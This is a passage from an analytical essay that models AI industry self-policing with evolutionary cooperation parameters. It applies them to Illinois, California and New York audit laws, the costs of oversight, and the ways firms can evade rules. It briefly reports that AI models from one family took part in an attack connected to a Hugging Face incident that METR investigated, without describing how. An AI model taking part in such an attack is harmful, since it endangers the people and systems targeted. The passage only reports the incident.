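A regulator could estimate the detection rate from two independent audits of the same firm. Suppose that the first team finds 12 deviations and the second finds ten, with six in common. The first team found six of the second team's ten, so its detection rate is about 60 per cent and the firm has about 20 deviations. This assumes that the teams don't tend to overlook the same deviations. The regulator could also put a known number of faults into a set of test files and count how many the auditors find, much as the honeybee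 experiments began with a known number of worker-laid eggs. The Illinois Act requires neither method, but either would cost little compared with the audits themselves.

### What does oversight cost, and who pays?

Who pays for enforcement is fairly easy to observe. In Illinois, each large developer hires and pays its own auditor, and the large developers together cover the state's costs of running the law in proportion to their shares. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a similar charge in New York. No large developer can therefore leave these costs to the others, which removes the second-order free-rider problem among them. Developers below the revenue threshold pay nothing, although they also benefit if the industry becomes more trustworthy.

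In Illinois, though, the firms choose the auditors who police them, which has no parallel in Frank's model. The Act bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payments that depend on the results, but an auditor that reports many faults may still lose next year's contract. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified auditors at first. This shortage could make a strict auditor harder to replace, but it could also make it harder to find auditors with no ties to the industry.

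California's legislators weakened one safeguard of this kind. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited firm for 12 months after the audit. According to CalMatters' summary, the final law bars this only during the audit. Legislators also removed an incentive from SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version under which courts would have presumed that a developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Without that protection, a firm that volunteers for assessment bears the burden alone, while its rivals share any gain in public trust.

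The cost of oversight is less clear. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. The figure excludes the investigators' time. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives a state estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the register of auditors, based on an earlier version of the bill.

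For a firm with $20 billion in revenue, $400,000 is 0.002 per cent. The parameter c is the cost of complete policing as a share of the firm's fitness, so this figure is not c. If METR's investigation suppressed 1 per cent of harmful competition, complete policing would cost 100 times as much, or 0.2 per cent. Calculating c therefore requires measuring a, the share of harmful competition suppressed, even when the exact cost of an investigation is known.

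Harré divides the cost of a rule into monitoring, enforcement, coordination and adaptation, but he doesn't estimate any of them. METR's credits paid for monitoring only. A delayed release may cost more than all four. If outside testing holds back a product that earns $1 billion a year by two weeks, the firm forgoes up to $38 million, almost a hundred times the value of the credits. Some of that money may be delayed rather than lost, and outsiders rarely know how much of a delay testing caused.

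### What does it cost to get round the rules?

Frank's parameter d is the fitness a member loses through competitive effort, including effort spent avoiding policing. A firm can avoid oversight in several ways, which differ widely in cost.

- **Moving.** Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to people in those states. Moving the head office therefore achieves nothing unless the firm also gives up its customers there.
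- **Staying below the thresholds.** Illinois counts the computing power used for later adjustments to a model as well as its original training, and it counts the revenue of affiliated companies. Splitting the work into stages or subsidiaries therefore doesn't help.
- **Restricting auditors.** A developer can stop auditors from copying documents or taking notes if it has security reasons, and this costs it almost nothing.
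- **Promising less.** Illinois can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the developer writes that framework. To weaken it, the firm has only to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The last route may be the most important. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). This was months before the Illinois law, so Anthropic wasn't evading it, but a developer could weaken its commitments in the same way to avoid a future breach.

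Software can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Harré describes an Amazon scheduling system that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which technically complied with company policy. Amazon eventually abandoned the system after absences, safety incidents and protests. The harm from evading the policy came later and fell partly on the workers.

These routes take different kinds of effort, and no common unit measures them, so d has no counterpart. This is a serious gap, because in Frank's model even d = 0.01 kept competitiveness well below 1. A large firm may have little reason to evade enforcement in Illinois, since paying a $3 million penalty is probably cheaper than giving up the state's customers.

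### How much does each firm share in the others' losses?

For equal firms with no shared owners, r is 1/n, so five such firms have r = 0.2. Illinois must publish a list of the large developers that register, which will give a usable n from 2027.

Shared owners would raise r. Suppose that the owners of one of the five firms also hold 10 per cent of each of the other four. They bear all of their own firm's losses and a tenth of each rival's, so their average stake in the group is (1 + 4 × 0.1)/5, or 0.28. Illinois will collect some of the necessary ownership data. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent, but publicly traded ones must name only owners of at least 50 per cent. A fund with 8 per cent of two publicly traded developers would not be named. Illinois law also requires publication of the developers' names but doesn't expressly require publication of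 their owners' names. Even complete data would be hard to interpret, because an investor with a small stake usually can't decide how hard a firm competes.

The number of developers may change quickly. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, while analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Estimating r requires a count of firms rather than models, because r would fall to 0.03 if 30 equal firms made one model each but stay at 0.2 if the same five firms made all 30.

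Anthropic's change to its pause commitment is consistent with a low r. In the pasture model, a firm with an r of 0.2 settles at a competitiveness of 0.8, which is only a little restraint. But a single decision can't establish the value of r, and a company might make the same change because it had come to think the risks were smaller.

### Sharing, groups and movement between them

None of the AI rules redistributes profits from developers that gain to developers that lose, the way foragers share food. Penalties in Illinois go into a fund that the Attorney General administers, and the shared fees divide the cost of oversight but do not redistribute profits. Under these rules, τ is zero. A counterpart to food sharing would need something like a common fund that took a fixed share of every developer's profits and divided the total equally among them.

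The number of groups, G, is hard to measure. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, each member lives in one group and shares its fate. Three US states and the EU now have laws on the most powerful models, but these jurisdictions do not fit that definition, because a large developer sells in all four and so belongs to all of them at once. Federal rules could further reduce the differences between states, because Illinois will accept compliance with a designated federal standard that is at least as strict as its own law on incident reporting and audits. Countries with their own leading developers would be more like groups, but there are few of them.

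Migration between firms is hard to count because none of the state laws requires firms to report when engineers change employers. Copying between governments is easier to track. California, New York and Illinois now use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and they have had the same maximum penalty for a first violation since New York cut its own tenfold.

When states copy one another's rules, they sometimes keep the stricter version or add to it. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, as New York does, while California gives them 15 days. Illinois also added an audit that the other two lack. Even so, the states' rules are now so similar that it would be hard to find out whether stricter ones help or harm a state's developers.

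### What would unrestrained competition destroy?

The remaining quantity is h, the share of the developers' common value that full competition would destroy. Such a loss might happen if a series of accidents drove customers away from the whole industry. The following calculation, which is not from a published source, applies Frank's formula to five imaginary firms.

In his original model, policing spreads whenever its cost is below 1 − r, which is 0.8 for five equal firms. Suppose that competitiveness can't exceed 1, because the most a firm can do is skip every safety measure, and that the group's output is 1 − hZ instead of 1 − Z.

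1. If h is below 0.8, every firm competes at the maximum of 1. Each would go further if it could, so without policing the firms keep a share 1 − h of their common value.
2. One firm starts to police with a small effort a, which lowers its own value by a fraction ca.
3. The average effort in the group rises by ra, which saves hra of the common value. As a fraction of what was left, the gain is hra/(1 − h).
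4. Policing therefore spreads if **c < h·r/(1 − h)**.

The last column of the table gives the highest cost at which all five firms are better off if a law makes each of them police completely. Each firm then keeps 1 − c of its value instead of 1 − h, so the limit is h.

| Share of common value at risk (h) | Highest cost at which a firm starts policing alone | Highest cost at which all five gain from a binding rule |
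|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The limit for a firm acting alone varies by a factor of 400 across the rows, although the number of firms is the same in each. The choice between a proportional and a fixed cost made a large difference among 100 strangers but matters less here when h is small. With a fixed cost, the limit is h·r, which is 0.1 at h = 0.5 and 0.02 at h = 0.1.

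The two limits differ because a firm that polices alone pays the whole cost but receives only a fifth of the benefit. Suppose that complete policing costs two weeks of each year's revenue, or 3.8 per cent. A single firm would start policing only if h were above 16 per cent, but a rule binding all five firms would benefit them if h were above 3.8 per cent.

Firms that police themselves voluntarily can also do far less policing than would benefit them. With h = 0.5 and c = 0.15, voluntary policing settles at 28 per cent of complete policing and leaves each firm with 0.61 of its potential value, compared with 0.5 without policing and 0.85 under a binding rule. This supports laws such as the Illinois audit requirement over voluntary schemes such as SB 813, but only if h is large enough and audits suppress harmful competition, and no one has measured either.

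The legal definitions don't give a value for h, because they cover harm to anyone, whereas h counts only what the developers lose. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If five firms with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion had to pay for $1 billion of damage, they would lose 1 per cent of that revenue. If the victims couldn't recover anything and customers stayed, the developers would lose almost nothing and would have little reason to police one another, however many people an accident harmed. The value of h therefore depends partly on liability law. The Act also excludes a fall in share prices from its definition of damage, although such a fall across the industry would be one of the clearest signs that the developers had a common stake.

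Researchers could estimate part of h by tracking developers' sales after an accident at one firm. If customers left every developer, the loss would be common, and h would be the share of sales lost that way, adjusted for how often such accidents happen. If customers moved to rivals instead, those rivals would benefit and have less reason to prevent the next accident. A single incident would give only a rough estimate, because sales also change when firms release new models. To compare h with c, researchers would also need to know which accidents more careful competitors would have avoided.
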